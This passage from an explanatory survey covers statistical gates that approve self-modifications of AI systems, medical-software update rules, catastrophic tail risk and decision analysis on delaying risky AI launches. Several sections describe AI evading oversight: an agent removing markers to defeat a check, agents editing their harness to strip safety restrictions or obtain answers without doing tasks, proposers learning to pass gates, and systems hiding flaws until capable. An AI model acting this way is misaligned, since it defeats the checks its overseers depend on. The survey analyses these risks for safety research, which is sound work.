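The formula also requires the gate to fix *n* in advance. To check results as they come in, the gate can instead keep a running score. The score starts at 1, and after each pair the gate multiplies it by 1 + λ*X*, where *X* is the difference and λ is a fraction chosen beforehand. The gate adopts the candidate if the score reaches 1/α*ₖ*, which is 40 at the first test and about 20 million at the thousandth. If the candidate is no improvement, the score is a supermartingale, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α*ₖ* is at most α*ₖ*.

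### What the gate prevented and what it cost

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a problem small enough to know which changes were improvements. A program estimated 36 integrals numerically, and each proposed change altered the number of intervals it used, from 8 up to 64. The program's score was the share of integrals it estimated to within 0.001. They ran 2,000 simulations of 40 proposals each and compared several rules.

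| Rule | Runs with a wrong adoption | Average final score | Pairs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt if better on eight sampled tasks | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Test each change at a 5% error level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Use a shared error budget of 5% | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Under the eight-task rule, every run with a wrong adoption included at least one change that made the program worse. The full gate led to no wrong adoptions in 2,000 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.19%, but it needed nearly nine times as many pairs as the eight-task rule. The experiment gives no evidence that the shared budget helps, because testing each change separately worked equally well and took slightly less testing. When the integrals had to be right to within 0.0001, even the eight-task rule led to no wrong adoptions, and it reached the same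 final score as the gate with about a third of the testing.

In another set of simulations, the proposals included improvements, harmful changes and changes with no effect. The shared budget cut the share of runs with a wrong adoption from 3–4% under separate tests to at most 0.2%, but the gate also adopted fewer improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.25, it adopted about 5.0 useful changes per run, compared with 5.4 under separate tests. When the largest gain was 0.10, it adopted only 0.3, compared with 1.3, and the system's total improvement was about a quarter as large.

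Nearly all the errors the shared budget prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and separate tests let a harmful change through in at most one run out of 2,000. In these simulations the system gave up a lot of improvement for very little extra safety, partly because each test stopped after 512 pairs. At the tenth test, the gate had only a 4.6% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10, and no valid test limited to 512 pairs could have exceeded 14.6%.

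Wu and colleagues also used the gate to train an image classifier. On 25,000 sampled pairs, the first candidate scored 11.9 points higher than the incumbent, and the gate adopted it. Further training from the new version produced a second candidate, which scored 0.4 points higher on development data but showed no gain on the fresh sample, so the gate rejected it. The procedure therefore works on a real network, but two decisions are too few to show how often it errs. In the revised paper, Wu and colleagues no longer count some earlier results as certified improvements, because the plotted bounds don't support them.

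### Approving updates to medical software

Regulators of medical software faced a similar problem earlier. A company can easily retrain a program that reads brain scans, but the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only locked versions. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; final version 2021) examined how an automatic rule could approve a long series of updates. It took into account that some proposed updates may be harmful, since a company may want to sell something new even if it is no better.

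Their main concern was bio-creep, a gradual decline through updates that each look acceptable. Suppose a rule compares each update with the last approved version and allows a loss of up to 5 percentage points on one measure if another improves. One update lowers sensitivity, the share of sick patients the program detects, by 2.5 points and raises specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, by 1.25. The next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points, so after 20 updates both are down by 12.5 points. When Feng and colleagues simulated updates that traded the two measures this way, the software consistently got worse under a rule that compared each update only with the last approved version.

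Their solution was to compare each proposal with every version approved so far and limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. An infinitely long window would limit the chance of ever making a bad approval, but the allowance for errors could then only shrink, so good updates would become harder and harder to approve.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge this paper as a major predecessor. Their gate prevents creep in the average score by requiring every change to be a strict improvement. But if the score combines sensitivity and specificity, one can fall as long as the other rises by more. Feng and colleagues limit the loss on each measure separately, which is safer when a mistake on one of them kills people.

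Regulators have moved cautiously. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after it goes on sale, reports that the United States had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, and that devices on the market are generally still locked. Guidance from August 2025 lets manufacturers specify planned changes in advance, along with the criteria for making them.

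### SEA and Safe Harness

Sengupta's SEA, a system from 2026, deals with a problem that the Statistical Gödel Machine leaves open. It confines self-modification to a small add-on and the surrounding software, and uses a gate based on that of Wu and colleagues. Sengupta points out that most guarantees about learning assume that the data and the evaluator exist independently of the learner, whereas an agent that changes itself may produce both. If it does, the guarantees may still hold, but nobody has proved it. SEA therefore widens its margin of error to allow for shifts that the agent's own changes cause, and tests whether its results are changing over time. It is still an unproved conjecture that the guarantees hold with these measures.

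SEA's gate can only choose among things the frozen model already does. To give it more options, SEA has the model try many repairs for a software bug and check them with tests it writes from the bug report. A test counts only if it fails on the unrepaired code, which excludes tests that any code would pass. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench, these additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the gain may be luck.

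In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study changes to the software around a frozen model. They worry that an agent may learn to do tasks it used to fail while getting worse at tasks it used to do well, so their rule has two conditions. The modified agent must gain enough on the tasks the current agent fails, and its performance on the other tasks must not change by more than a set amount on average.

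Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and better results on those tasks would raise its overall average by 10 points. If performance on the other 60% may change by up to 10 points, the overall average loses at most 6 points, so the net gain is at least 4. The rule also subtracts an allowance for sampling error. Cai and colleagues prove that these guaranteed gains add up over successive changes, while the total chance of error stays within a fixed limit.

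Because of this caution, no improvement can pass once the agent succeeds on about 91% of its tasks, given the same 10-point allowance and a score that only counts successes. The rule assumes a possible loss of 9.1 points on those tasks, and only about 9 points are left to gain. Cai and colleagues propose another rule that measures each candidate's actual losses and can approve improvements above this level. But the smaller the remaining gains, the more test runs any reliable rule needs in the worst case.

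Cai and colleagues also tried the two-condition approach on data-science programming tasks. Three methods each produced 96 candidate changes, and the gate accepted only 2 of the 288. When they retested the candidates on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared good enough, depending on the method. Further runs showed that one rejected candidate raised the average on those tasks by at least 5.6 points. The original test had used only 48 tasks, too few to confirm that this candidate was good enough.

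### A better average with a fatal tail

All these gates can work perfectly and still accept a fatal change. Suppose the current version of a system completes 70% of its tasks and never causes a catastrophe. A new version completes 75% but causes a catastrophe in one task in a million. If a catastrophe scores 0, like any other failed task, the new version still averages 0.75, a real gain of 0.05. Because the change raises the average score, accepting it is not an error by the gate's standard, and the catastrophe doesn't count against the error budget.

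The first test needs roughly 9,500 pairs, and the chance that they include the fatal situation is less than 1%. Even if they did, it would lower the observed average by only about one ten-thousandth. If the adopted system performs a million tasks a day, the chance of catastrophe on the first day is 63%.

One could give catastrophe a much lower score, say −100,000. The new version's average then falls by 0.1, which outweighs the gain of 0.05, so the gate should reject it. But the gate must also be able to accept a harmless version with the same gain, and because the Hoeffding margin grows with the range of possible scores, that would now take about 10¹⁴ pairs. Better tests for rare, large losses need far fewer, but they still have to rule out a catastrophe rate of one in two million, at which the penalty would cancel the gain. At the first test's error level, that takes about seven million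 pairs without a catastrophe. If the rate that matters is 10⁻¹¹, it takes hundreds of billions.

Compressing the scores to a smaller range doesn't solve this, because the gate would then certify a different average. Making catastrophe a separate measure, as Feng and colleagues do with sensitivity, doesn't solve it either, because the gate still has to estimate a very small probability. Wu and colleagues say their result does not bound catastrophic tail losses. Cai and colleagues' guarantees also concern averages, although they describe an extension that would protect particular groups of tasks. The extension might help with a known danger, such as deleting files, if testers can sample enough relevant cases, but it wouldn't help with a danger nobody has thought of.

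### Keeping the gate out of reach

The theorem assumes that the gate does exactly what its designers specified. This assumption can easily fail. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the agent that removed the markers defeated the check just by changing the record. Wu and colleagues therefore keep the scoring code, the test data, the decision rule and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that candidates can't change. Anyone who wants to change that layer needs a separate argument that the new gate is valid, because approval under the old rule doesn't cover it.

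*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent able to edit the software that runs it may remove safety restrictions or get answers without doing the task. Its safeguards include isolated test environments, limited network access, a check that rejects edits outside the permitted code, and a search of the test records for cheating. All of them are in parts of the system the agent can't modify.

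This conflicts with the purpose of a seed AI, which may include improving its own methods of judging improvements. Zhang and colleagues kept their archive and their method of choosing parents fixed, though they suggest opening these to modification later. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes newer systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can already edit their own self-modification procedure. Such a system can still have a fixed gate, but then it isn't free to rewrite everything. A more capable system might also bypass the protection. The theorem doesn't cover that risk, so engineers have to estimate it separately.

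Protecting the test data from edits is not enough if the system can learn their contents. Wu and colleagues drew both of their image tests from the same pool of 49,968 pictures. Fresh random draws keep the result valid for that pool, but a system that gets enough feedback from it can become very good at those pictures without getting better at recognising others.

### When the world no longer matches the test

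The certificate holds only for the distribution the designers declared. Suppose a new version gained 0.05 in testing, but actual use includes kinds of situations that the test did not. If the old version always succeeds in those situations and the new one always fails, the gain disappears once they make up just under 5% of cases. If failure in them is catastrophic, far fewer such cases are enough to outweigh the gain.

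Gradual change is easier to handle if someone can measure it. Feng and colleagues recommend running their procedure only while the comparisons between versions stay reasonably constant. Cai and colleagues give a version of their theorem that subtracts the total drift from the guaranteed gain. They also give a correction for when users respond to an update by asking for different things, but to use it, designers need an upper bound on the size of this effect before they release the update.

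A seed AI could make such a limit very hard to find. A faster version might take on tasks nobody gave the old one, use new tools or interact with copies of itself. Wu and colleagues note that dividing time into periods, each with its own error budget, doesn't solve the problem. In every period, someone still has to justify in advance the assumption that the test cases are drawn from the situations the new version will meet.

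## Whether a statistical gate can allow endless improvement at limited risk

The Statistical Gödel Machine limits its total risk of wrongly adopting a candidate by making each test stricter than the last. Stricter tests also reject more good candidates, so the gate might eventually accept almost nothing. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, argues that this happens to any gate that classifies candidates as safe or unsafe from their measured features, while a gate based on verification avoids it. The theory is in Scrivens's companion paper. Both papers are preprints, and neither appears to have received a published reply.

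Let *w*ₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the *n*th candidate if that candidate is unsafe, and *u*ₙ the chance that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. Scrivens asks whether a gate can meet two conditions:

- The sum *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + … is finite, which limits the risk.
- The sum *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃ + … grows without limit, so that the system never stops improving.

The first is the finite-sum condition for some chance of never failing. The second means that if safe candidates keep coming, the expected number that the gate accepts grows without limit. Neither condition depends on whether a safe candidate makes the system better, so "useful" in this argument means only "safe".

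### Why a stricter gate loses good changes

Suppose the gate receives measurements *x* of each candidate, and that both safe and unsafe candidates can produce any *x*. Let *L*(*x*) be the rate at which safe candidates produce *x* divided by the rate at which unsafe ones do. The gate accepts a candidate when *x* falls in some set *A*.

1. The wrong-acceptance rate *w* is the share of unsafe candidates with *x* in *A*.
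2. To get the useful-acceptance rate *u*, count the same unsafe candidates but weight each one by *L*(*x*). The weights turn the frequencies of unsafe candidates into those of safe ones.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this weighted share is at most √*w* times a constant *C*, which is the square root of the average of *L*² among unsafe candidates.

So *u* ≤ *C*√*w*, and a gate that cuts *w* to a hundredth of its value lowers the upper bound on *u* to a tenth. Hölder's inequality, which is more general, gives *u* ≤ *C* × *w*^β for exponents β closer to 1, provided very large values of *L* are rare enough. Suppose *w*ₙ falls like 1/*n*^1.5. With β = 0.8, the bound on *u*ₙ falls like 1/*n*^1.2, which also has a finite sum. The same is true whenever *w*ₙ falls like 1/*n*^*p* with *p* above 1, because we can choose β close enough to 1 to keep *p*β above 1. A gate that limits its risk in this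 way can accept only a finite number of safe changes on average, even if it runs forever.

Some ways of limiting the risk fall outside this theorem. If *w*ₙ is proportional to 1/[*n*(ln *n*)²], its sum is finite, but it falls more slowly than 1/*n*^*p* for any *p* above 1. Suppose the measurements of safe and unsafe candidates follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres one standard deviation apart. For the best gate, *u*ₙ then exceeds *w*ₙ by a factor of roughly *e* to the power √(2 ln *n*), which eventually outgrows (ln *n*)². From some point on, *u*ₙ is therefore larger than 1/*n*, and since the sum of 1/*n* grows without limit, the sum of *u*ₙ does too. A classifier can therefore meet both conditions, but improvement would be far too slow to be of practical use.

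### What a million steps allow

Suppose, with the same two bell curves, that a gate shares a total budget of 1 equally over a million steps, so that it may accept one unsafe candidate in a million. It must then set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the centre of the unsafe curve. The safe curve is centred one standard deviation higher, so a safe candidate must score 3.75 standard deviations above the average for safe candidates to pass. About 0.0087% do, so the gate accepts about 87 changes if all million candidates are safe.

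A budget of 1 allows a lot of risk. If all the candidates were unsafe, the gate would accept one on average, and the chance of accepting at least one would be 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a budget of 0.01, which raises the threshold to 5.61 standard deviations. The gate then accepts only about 2 safe changes in a million.

These figures are too pessimistic in one way, because they count the risk as if every candidate were unsafe and the benefit as if every candidate were safe. If only one candidate in a thousand were unsafe, the gate could accept about 550 safe changes, still a tiny fraction of a million, at a total risk of 1%.

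In the theory, the 87 compares with 500,000 for a verifier. The 500,000 comes from assuming that the verifier passes half of all safe changes and no unsafe ones, then multiplying that half by a million.

### More evidence about each candidate

The figure of 87 also depends on the gate having equally little information about every candidate. If the gate can average *k* independent measurements of the same candidate, each separating safe from unsafe candidates by one standard deviation, the separation grows to √*k* standard deviations. The table shows how many of a million safe candidates the best gate would then accept.

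| Measurements per candidate | Accepted with a budget of 1 | Accepted with a budget of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 2 |
| 4 | 2,900 | 150 |
| 9 | 40,000 | 4,500 |
| 23 | 517,000 | 207,000 |
| 32 | 817,000 | 518,000 |

With 23 measurements per candidate, the classifier performs as well as the verifier is assumed to. For a trillion steps and a risk budget of 0.01, 59 measurements per candidate would be enough to accept half of the safe candidates.

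This is why the theorem doesn't conflict with the Statistical Gödel Machine. That gate's error levels fall roughly like 1/*k*², which is within the range the theorem covers, yet it has a 90% chance of finding an improvement of a given size at every test because its sample size grows with the logarithm of the required strictness. The theorem's extension to candidates that change over time too requires the separation to stay below a fixed limit, and growing samples eventually push it past any such limit.

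Other gates also gather evidence until they have enough. *PACE* (2026) describes one that updates a betting score after each test case. In one set of tests, with allowed error rates from 1% to 10% and 20 to 80 test cases, the gate adopted the single real improvement at every setting and made no false adoptions. Under a rule that adopted whatever scored higher, 33–53% of adoptions were false. To reduce testing, Sengupta first tries each candidate on one task the system is known to be able to solve and drops those that show no promise. The gate then uses its remaining tests where the evidence is weakest. These results support collecting more evidence, but a test with one real improvement is weak evidence that a gate would work for a million steps.

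More measurements help only if they are independent and carry information about safety. In three of Scrivens's simulated robots, the measured separation was between 0.059 and 0.091 standard deviations. The gate would need about 2,700 to 6,500 measurements of that quality per candidate to accept half of the safe changes with a budget of 1. Measuring the same network weights again would add no information, so new evidence has to come from running the candidate.

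If an unsafe candidate misbehaves in only one situation in a million, testers need about 18 million failure-free trials to reduce the chance of accepting it to 10⁻⁸. The number of trials grows in proportion to the rarity of the misbehaviour, but only logarithmically as the limit on that chance gets stricter. So for catastrophic failures, rarity is a much greater obstacle than Scrivens's theorem.

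The calculation also treats candidates as random draws. Moser and colleagues point out that once the process that proposes changes can anticipate the gate, it can optimise for passing the gate rather than for the real objective. Unsafe candidates would then look increasingly like safe ones, and the separation between the two would shrink. Scrivens lists the lack of any analysis of adversarial changes as a limitation of the work.

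### How the verifier works

Scrivens's verifier accepts a change if the new parameters are close enough to a setting already known to be safe. How close they must be depends on the margin *m*, which is how far the known setting's behaviour is from being unsafe, and the Lipschitz constant *L*, which caps how much behaviour can change per unit of change in the parameters. If the new parameters are less than *m*/*L* away from the known setting, the behaviour changes by less than *m*, so the new version is safe too.

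The first test used a neural network with 240 parameters that steers a simulated robot past three round obstacles. Scrivens searched for a network that avoided the obstacles on 100 fixed pairs of starting points and targets, and the best one never came closer than 0.326 to an obstacle. With *L* set at 44.57, the safe region has a radius of 0.326/44.57, or about 0.0073. Checking whether a change lies inside it takes 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for simulating the robot. All 200 random changes Scrivens tried inside the region were safe.

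The theorem covers every possible rule for accepting or rejecting, but it assumes overlap, meaning that safe and unsafe candidates can be indistinguishable to the gate. The verifier escapes the theorem because its region contains no unsafe candidates, so the assumption is false there. A classifier that measured the distance from the known setting would accept exactly the same changes. In these simulations, the parameters fully determine whether a change is safe, so overlap arises only because a gate has too little information or no way to use what it has. The important difference between gates is therefore how much usable information they have about a candidate, and a proof of the Lipschitz bound is one way to supply more.

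### What the experiments compared

Scrivens tried eighteen classifiers as gates for the obstacle-avoiding robot, and none met the two conditions. One fixed neural network accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another, retrained every 50 steps, accepted nothing after step 42. A deeper network classified all its training examples correctly, but its wrong-acceptance rates still added up to more than 50.

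These results show that the classifiers tested were poor, but they don't prove that every classifier must fail. Most used a fixed threshold, and any gate with a constant positive error rate breaks the first condition if it runs forever. On a simulated running robot, all five classifiers accepted a larger share of the unsafe changes than of the safe ones, so they had learned nothing useful. Another comparison gave three gates full simulations of each candidate. Over 200 steps, two accepted no unsafe changes, and the better one accepted 39% of the safe changes. The third accepted 26% of the unsafe changes and only about 19% of the safe ones. Full simulation therefore made reliable testing possible in this small world but did not guarantee it.

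The verifier did well partly because it was tested on much smaller changes than the classifiers were. In the first test, it accepted all 500 proposals, but they were about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers judged. At the classifiers' scale it accepted none, and Scrivens puts its acceptance rate there below one in a million.

Small steps can still add up. When the system reaches the edge of the region, Scrivens's procedure tests the new setting in full and draws a new region around it. After ten such regions, the robot's performance had risen by about 10%. But in the run Scrivens reports in detail, the margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050 because the optimiser moved towards the obstacles. On a simulated arm with obstacles in its workspace, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001. In one of the five runs on that arm, the verifier accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks, although it is supposed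 to accept none.

Such errors are possible because Scrivens estimated *L* in these runs by trying a few hundred small changes and multiplying the largest effect by 2.5. For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also derived mathematical bounds, which make the guarantee much firmer. But for the largest controller, the derived bound gives a region more than 700 times narrower than the estimate does.

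### The verifier on language models

A companion experiment used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and changed only a small add-on with 147,456 parameters. It counted a changed model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was less than twice that of the fine-tuned model. All 50 random changes inside the region met this standard, and the verifier's effective acceptance rate was 35%.

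That guarantee depends on an estimate of *L* from random probes, multiplied by five for safety. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives a radius of about 97, but the experiment used 2.53 because it capped the radius at half the size of the original parameters. The test wasn't very demanding, since 92 of 100 changes outside the region were also safe, and fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. When the companion paper derives *L* mathematically for a network of GPT-2's size, the region is so small that training would leave it after three or four steps.

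Scrivens then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion parameters, for 200 steps. The verifier passed 158 of them without a further check. For the other 42, the procedure ran a safety test of ten hostile prompts, and the model passed every time. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 tests and was unsafe at the end by the test's standard. Scrivens concludes that the mechanism works with any safety test. The mechanism did avoid most of the testing in both runs, but the second run's unsafe final model is hard to reconcile with a gate that makes no wrong acceptances.

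"Safe" therefore meant missing three obstacles on 100 fixed routes, predicting text tolerably well, or passing a test of 10 or 50 prompts. The verifier extends the test's result to nearby parameter settings, but it doesn't cover anything the test left out. Using it on a seed AI would require a starting version whose goals are known to be sound, a measure of how far those goals are from going wrong, and a proven limit on how quickly they change with the parameters, none of which exists. The verifier also can't be used to judge a rewrite that replaces the architecture, because the new system has no position near the old parameters.

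### A limit on the range of models a system can reach

Even with a sound gate, a system that keeps enlarging what it can represent may lose the ability to learn reliably from data. In the peer-reviewed paper *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) work out when this happens. They assume that the system, like a Gödel machine, changes itself only after proving that the change raises its utility, but they let that utility depend on the limited data at hand.

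Wang and colleagues prove that a learner can get reliably close to the best model it could reach through its changes, whatever distribution the data come from, if and only if the collection of all reachable models has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension of a collection is the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. For example, polynomials of degree *d* can divide *d* + 1 points on a line into positive and negative ones in any pattern, so their VC dimension is *d* + 1.

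If the dimension is at most *K*, a large enough sample gives a good estimate of the true error of every model in the collection at once, so the model that does best on the sample is close to the best overall. If the dimension is infinite, then for any sample size *m* there are 2*m* points that the reachable models can label in every possible way. Seeing the labels of *m* of them tells the learner nothing about the others, because some reachable model fits each possible pattern. If the labels are random, the learner gets half of the unseen points wrong on average. More data doesn't solve this, because it holds for every *m*.

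A system can lose any finite limit on the VC dimension of its reachable models through changes that each look sensible. Suppose it fits data with a polynomial and raises the degree by one whenever that improves its utility. Each step fits the data at least as well as the last, but without a cap on the degree, the collection of reachable models has no finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately doesn't prevent this, because a collection containing a single model has a VC dimension of zero, so a system could meet the limit at every step and still be able to reach any model.

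Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two requirements. The new models must belong to a family fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*. The error on a separate validation set must also fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest gap between validation error and true error for any model in the family, and τ is the improvement the designers want. The true error then falls by at least τ:

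1. The new model's true error is at most its validation error plus ε.
2. Its validation error is at most the old model's validation error minus 2ε + τ.
3. The old model's validation error is at most its true error plus ε.

With high probability, ε holds for all models in the family at once, so the gate can reuse the same validation set for any number of changes without increasing the total chance of error. But if *K* is a million and ε is 0.01, the validation set needs around ten billion examples, ignoring constant factors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do far better than such worst-case bounds predict. Exceeding the limit therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the system will fail.

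Their gate also can't keep accepting changes forever. If the error starts at 30% and every accepted change must lower it by at least one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 30 changes. More generally, a score with a maximum can rise endlessly only if the gains shrink towards zero, and smaller gains need larger tests. Suppose the *k*th change raises the score by 0.5/[*k*(*k* + 1)], so that the gains add up to 0.5. By the sample-size formula for the Statistical Gödel Machine, the hundredth test would need about 20 billion pairs of scores. Endless improvement on a fixed scale is therefore possible in principle at limited risk, but the tests soon become too large to be practical. A seed AI that moved on to new kinds of task could keep making large gains, but each new task would need its own test.

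The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper reports no experiments. Their theorems assume the data come from one unchanging distribution. Like the Statistical Gödel Machine's theorem, they concern only averages and hold only while the system cannot alter the gate. Wang and colleagues would also let the system edit the gate if every edit preserved the cap. Something must then protect the rule that judges those edits, and they don't claim to have solved this regress.

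## How much assurance to require before an irreversible step

No gate reduces the risk of a seed AI to zero, whether it relies on proofs or on tests, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the system runs. One way is to compare expected gains and losses. Let *B* be the benefit if the system works and *L* the loss if it causes a catastrophe, both measured against never running it. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, running the system is better than never running it when

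(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*

Suppose *B* is 100 and *L* is 1,000, in the same unit. The two sides are equal when *p* is 100/1,100, or about 9%. At a risk of 2%, the expected benefit is 98 and the expected loss is 20, so the expected net benefit is 78. By this rule the developers should run the system, but the rule only compares running it now with never running it.

### The price of a year's delay

Suppose a year of research would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. Running the system now is worth 78. Running it after that year is worth 99 − 10 = 89, minus the value lost to the delay, so waiting is better if that lost value is less than 11. In general, waiting breaks even when the value lost to the delay equals the reduction in risk multiplied by *B* + *L*, because avoiding a catastrophe both prevents the loss *L* and secures the benefit *B*.

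If the benefit arrives in equal parts over 50 years that end on a fixed date, a year's delay loses 2% of it, and the researchers should get the extra year. If the benefit arrives over only five years, perhaps because something better would then replace the system, the delay loses 20%, and the developers should go ahead.

Delaying an irreversible step helps only if people use the time to reduce the risk. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. Anthropic, where he is chief executive, has postponed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he would extend the delay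 if progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial". In the 50-year example, the loss from a six-week delay is about 0.23, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 5,000.

A company may see the trade-off differently, because it bears the lost sales itself while everyone shares the loss from a catastrophe. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its pause in training as a competitive disadvantage that it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

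Waiting can also be dangerous. Suppose there is an 11% chance that a rival launches the first seed AI during the year, and a 10% chance that the rival's system would then cause a catastrophe. The total risk after waiting is again about 2%, so the careful developer has gained nothing. Waiting is worse than launching if the developer's own system would have prevented some other, equally bad disaster that has more than about a 1% chance of happening that year.

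### Future generations and disputed odds

Suppose the benefit *B* of 100 and the loss *L* of 1,000 each cover 50 years. If both last 50,000 years instead, *B* becomes 100,000 and *L* becomes 1,000,000. The highest risk at which running the system beats never running it is still 9%, because both have grown by the same factor. But the largest loss from delay that a one-percentage-point cut in risk would justify rises from 11 to 11,000, while a year's delay still loses only 2. Another year of research would then be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only two in a million.

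Counting future generations in the loss but not in the benefit gives a much stricter limit on risk. With *B* at 100 and *L* at 1,000,000, the system shouldn't run unless the risk is below 0.01%. Leaving future generations out of the benefit would make sense if the benefits were temporary, such as a few years' lead over a competitor, but not if the system's discoveries would benefit people for as long as a catastrophe would harm them.

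Taking a long view hardly changes the limits for rivals and other disasters, because those dangers threaten future generations too. It is therefore a strong reason to put safety research ahead of getting the benefits sooner, but not to wait while someone less careful goes ahead.

People also disagree about the probability. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AI safety institute, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will make humans extinct at around 50%. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* adds that nobody can test such predictions. Suppose pessimists give a system a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and optimists give it 0.1%. With the original figures of 100 and 1,000, anyone who gives the pessimists more than an 18% chance of being right should not run the system, because the average risk then exceeds 9%.

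Disagreement can also make waiting more valuable. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the system's design has a serious flaw, which would make the risk 50%, and otherwise there is no risk. The overall risk is still 2%. If a year's research would show whether the flaw exists, the developers could run the system if it is sound and abandon it otherwise. That plan is worth 96 minus the loss from delay, so they should accept a loss of up to 18, compared with 11 when research only halves the risk. Research that only produces more opinions about the odds wouldn't have this value.

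### A 10% chance of full safety

A developer that insists on a guarantee of safety may wait a very long time. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala and a co-author criticised the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) for planning to find a perfect theory of safe AI and build a system from it before anyone else built one. They preferred a strategy with a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to one with a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. Multiplying these numbers gives a 16% chance of a safe outcome for the imperfect strategy and 10% for the perfect one.

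They also expected teams that used whatever worked to be far ahead of a team held back by theory. Such teams would build their systems anyway, so even an imperfect safety measure was better than none. This prediction had largely come true by 2026, since the systems closest to a seed AI are trained neural networks that nobody has proved safe.

In the reply discussed earlier, Yudkowsky gave such 40% proposals no chance. He advised people to take one part of the problem and ask how they could solve it and know that they had solved it. If there is more than a 37.5% chance that he is right about the imperfect strategy, its chance of a safe outcome falls from 0.16 to below 0.10. Sotala and his co-author warned that when people say "99%" on intuition, they should say 70%. But even if we are only 70% confident in Yudkowsky's judgement, the chance of a safe outcome falls to about 0.05.

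That comparison doesn't address the 10% chance of complete safety, which nobody has measured either. Research on agents that trust their successors has not come close to producing a theory that a developer could use. If the chance of complete safety is really 1%, the imperfect strategy is still better, even at 0.05 instead of 0.16. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to distrust the 0.16, but it doesn't make his own approach likely to succeed.

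The comparison also leaves out what happens when each strategy fails. If theorists don't find a proof, a careful developer can decide not to launch. The imperfect strategy has a 40% chance of leading to a launch, and the launched system then has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. Overall, that gives a 16% chance of a safe system, a 24% chance of catastrophe and a 60% chance of no launch. If a safe system is worth 100 and a catastrophe is worth −1,000, the imperfect strategy is worth 16 − 240 = −224, and the search for a proof is worth 10.

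Suppose that a rival will certainly launch a catastrophic system if the careful developer launches nothing. Every failure then ends in catastrophe, so the imperfect strategy is better because its chance of success is 0.16 rather than 0.10. If the rival's launch is uncertain, and the benefit and loss stay the same, the imperfect strategy is better only when that launch is more than 78% likely. The case against insisting on guarantees therefore depends mainly on what other developers will do, and an enforceable agreement between them would greatly weaken that case.

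Sotala and a co-author didn't want to abandon theory. They thought researchers could pursue both strategies at once, and that even a design derived from a perfect theory would need ordinary safeguards, because its builders would have to make practical compromises. If one strategy's success doesn't affect the other's and there are enough people for both, the chance that at least one works is about 24%. If splitting the effort halves each strategy's chance, the combined chance falls to about 13%, which is lower than the chance from pursuing the imperfect strategy alone.

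They also granted that if the first general AI was certain to improve itself explosively soon after its creation, seeking a proof could be right, however unlikely it was to succeed. A defender of the post later called this the real disagreement. If progress is slower, people might keep imperfect systems under control long enough to finish something better.

Under the post, a commenter proposed several layers of protection, so that an error in one would not be fatal. Another expected a superhuman system to find a single weakness that defeated them all. The first replied that the layers still add some safety unless they all fail together. Yudkowsky accepted such checks as fallbacks, because they might reveal an unsafe approach early enough to abandon it, but he objected to using them to find a fault, correct it and declare the system safe again.

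### Whether smaller failures would come first

People can find and correct faults only if something goes wrong on a small scale first. A participant in another forum discussion expected that, before any failure large enough to end civilisation, people would see smaller ones with the same cause, understand them and fix the problem. The participant argued that a system that works against people must at some point have learned that doing so benefits it, and that people could notice it learning this.

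A sceptic in the discussion saw no reason to expect every fault of a very capable system to appear first in a weaker one. A system may aim at something close to what people want and behave well until it is clever enough to exploit the difference. It may also behave in new ways once it understands its own training. The optimist thought developers would know the pattern from earlier cases, such as recommendation software that optimised for clicks, but admitted that the argument could not justify more than 99% confidence, which is not enough for a decision that requires the risk to be below 1%.

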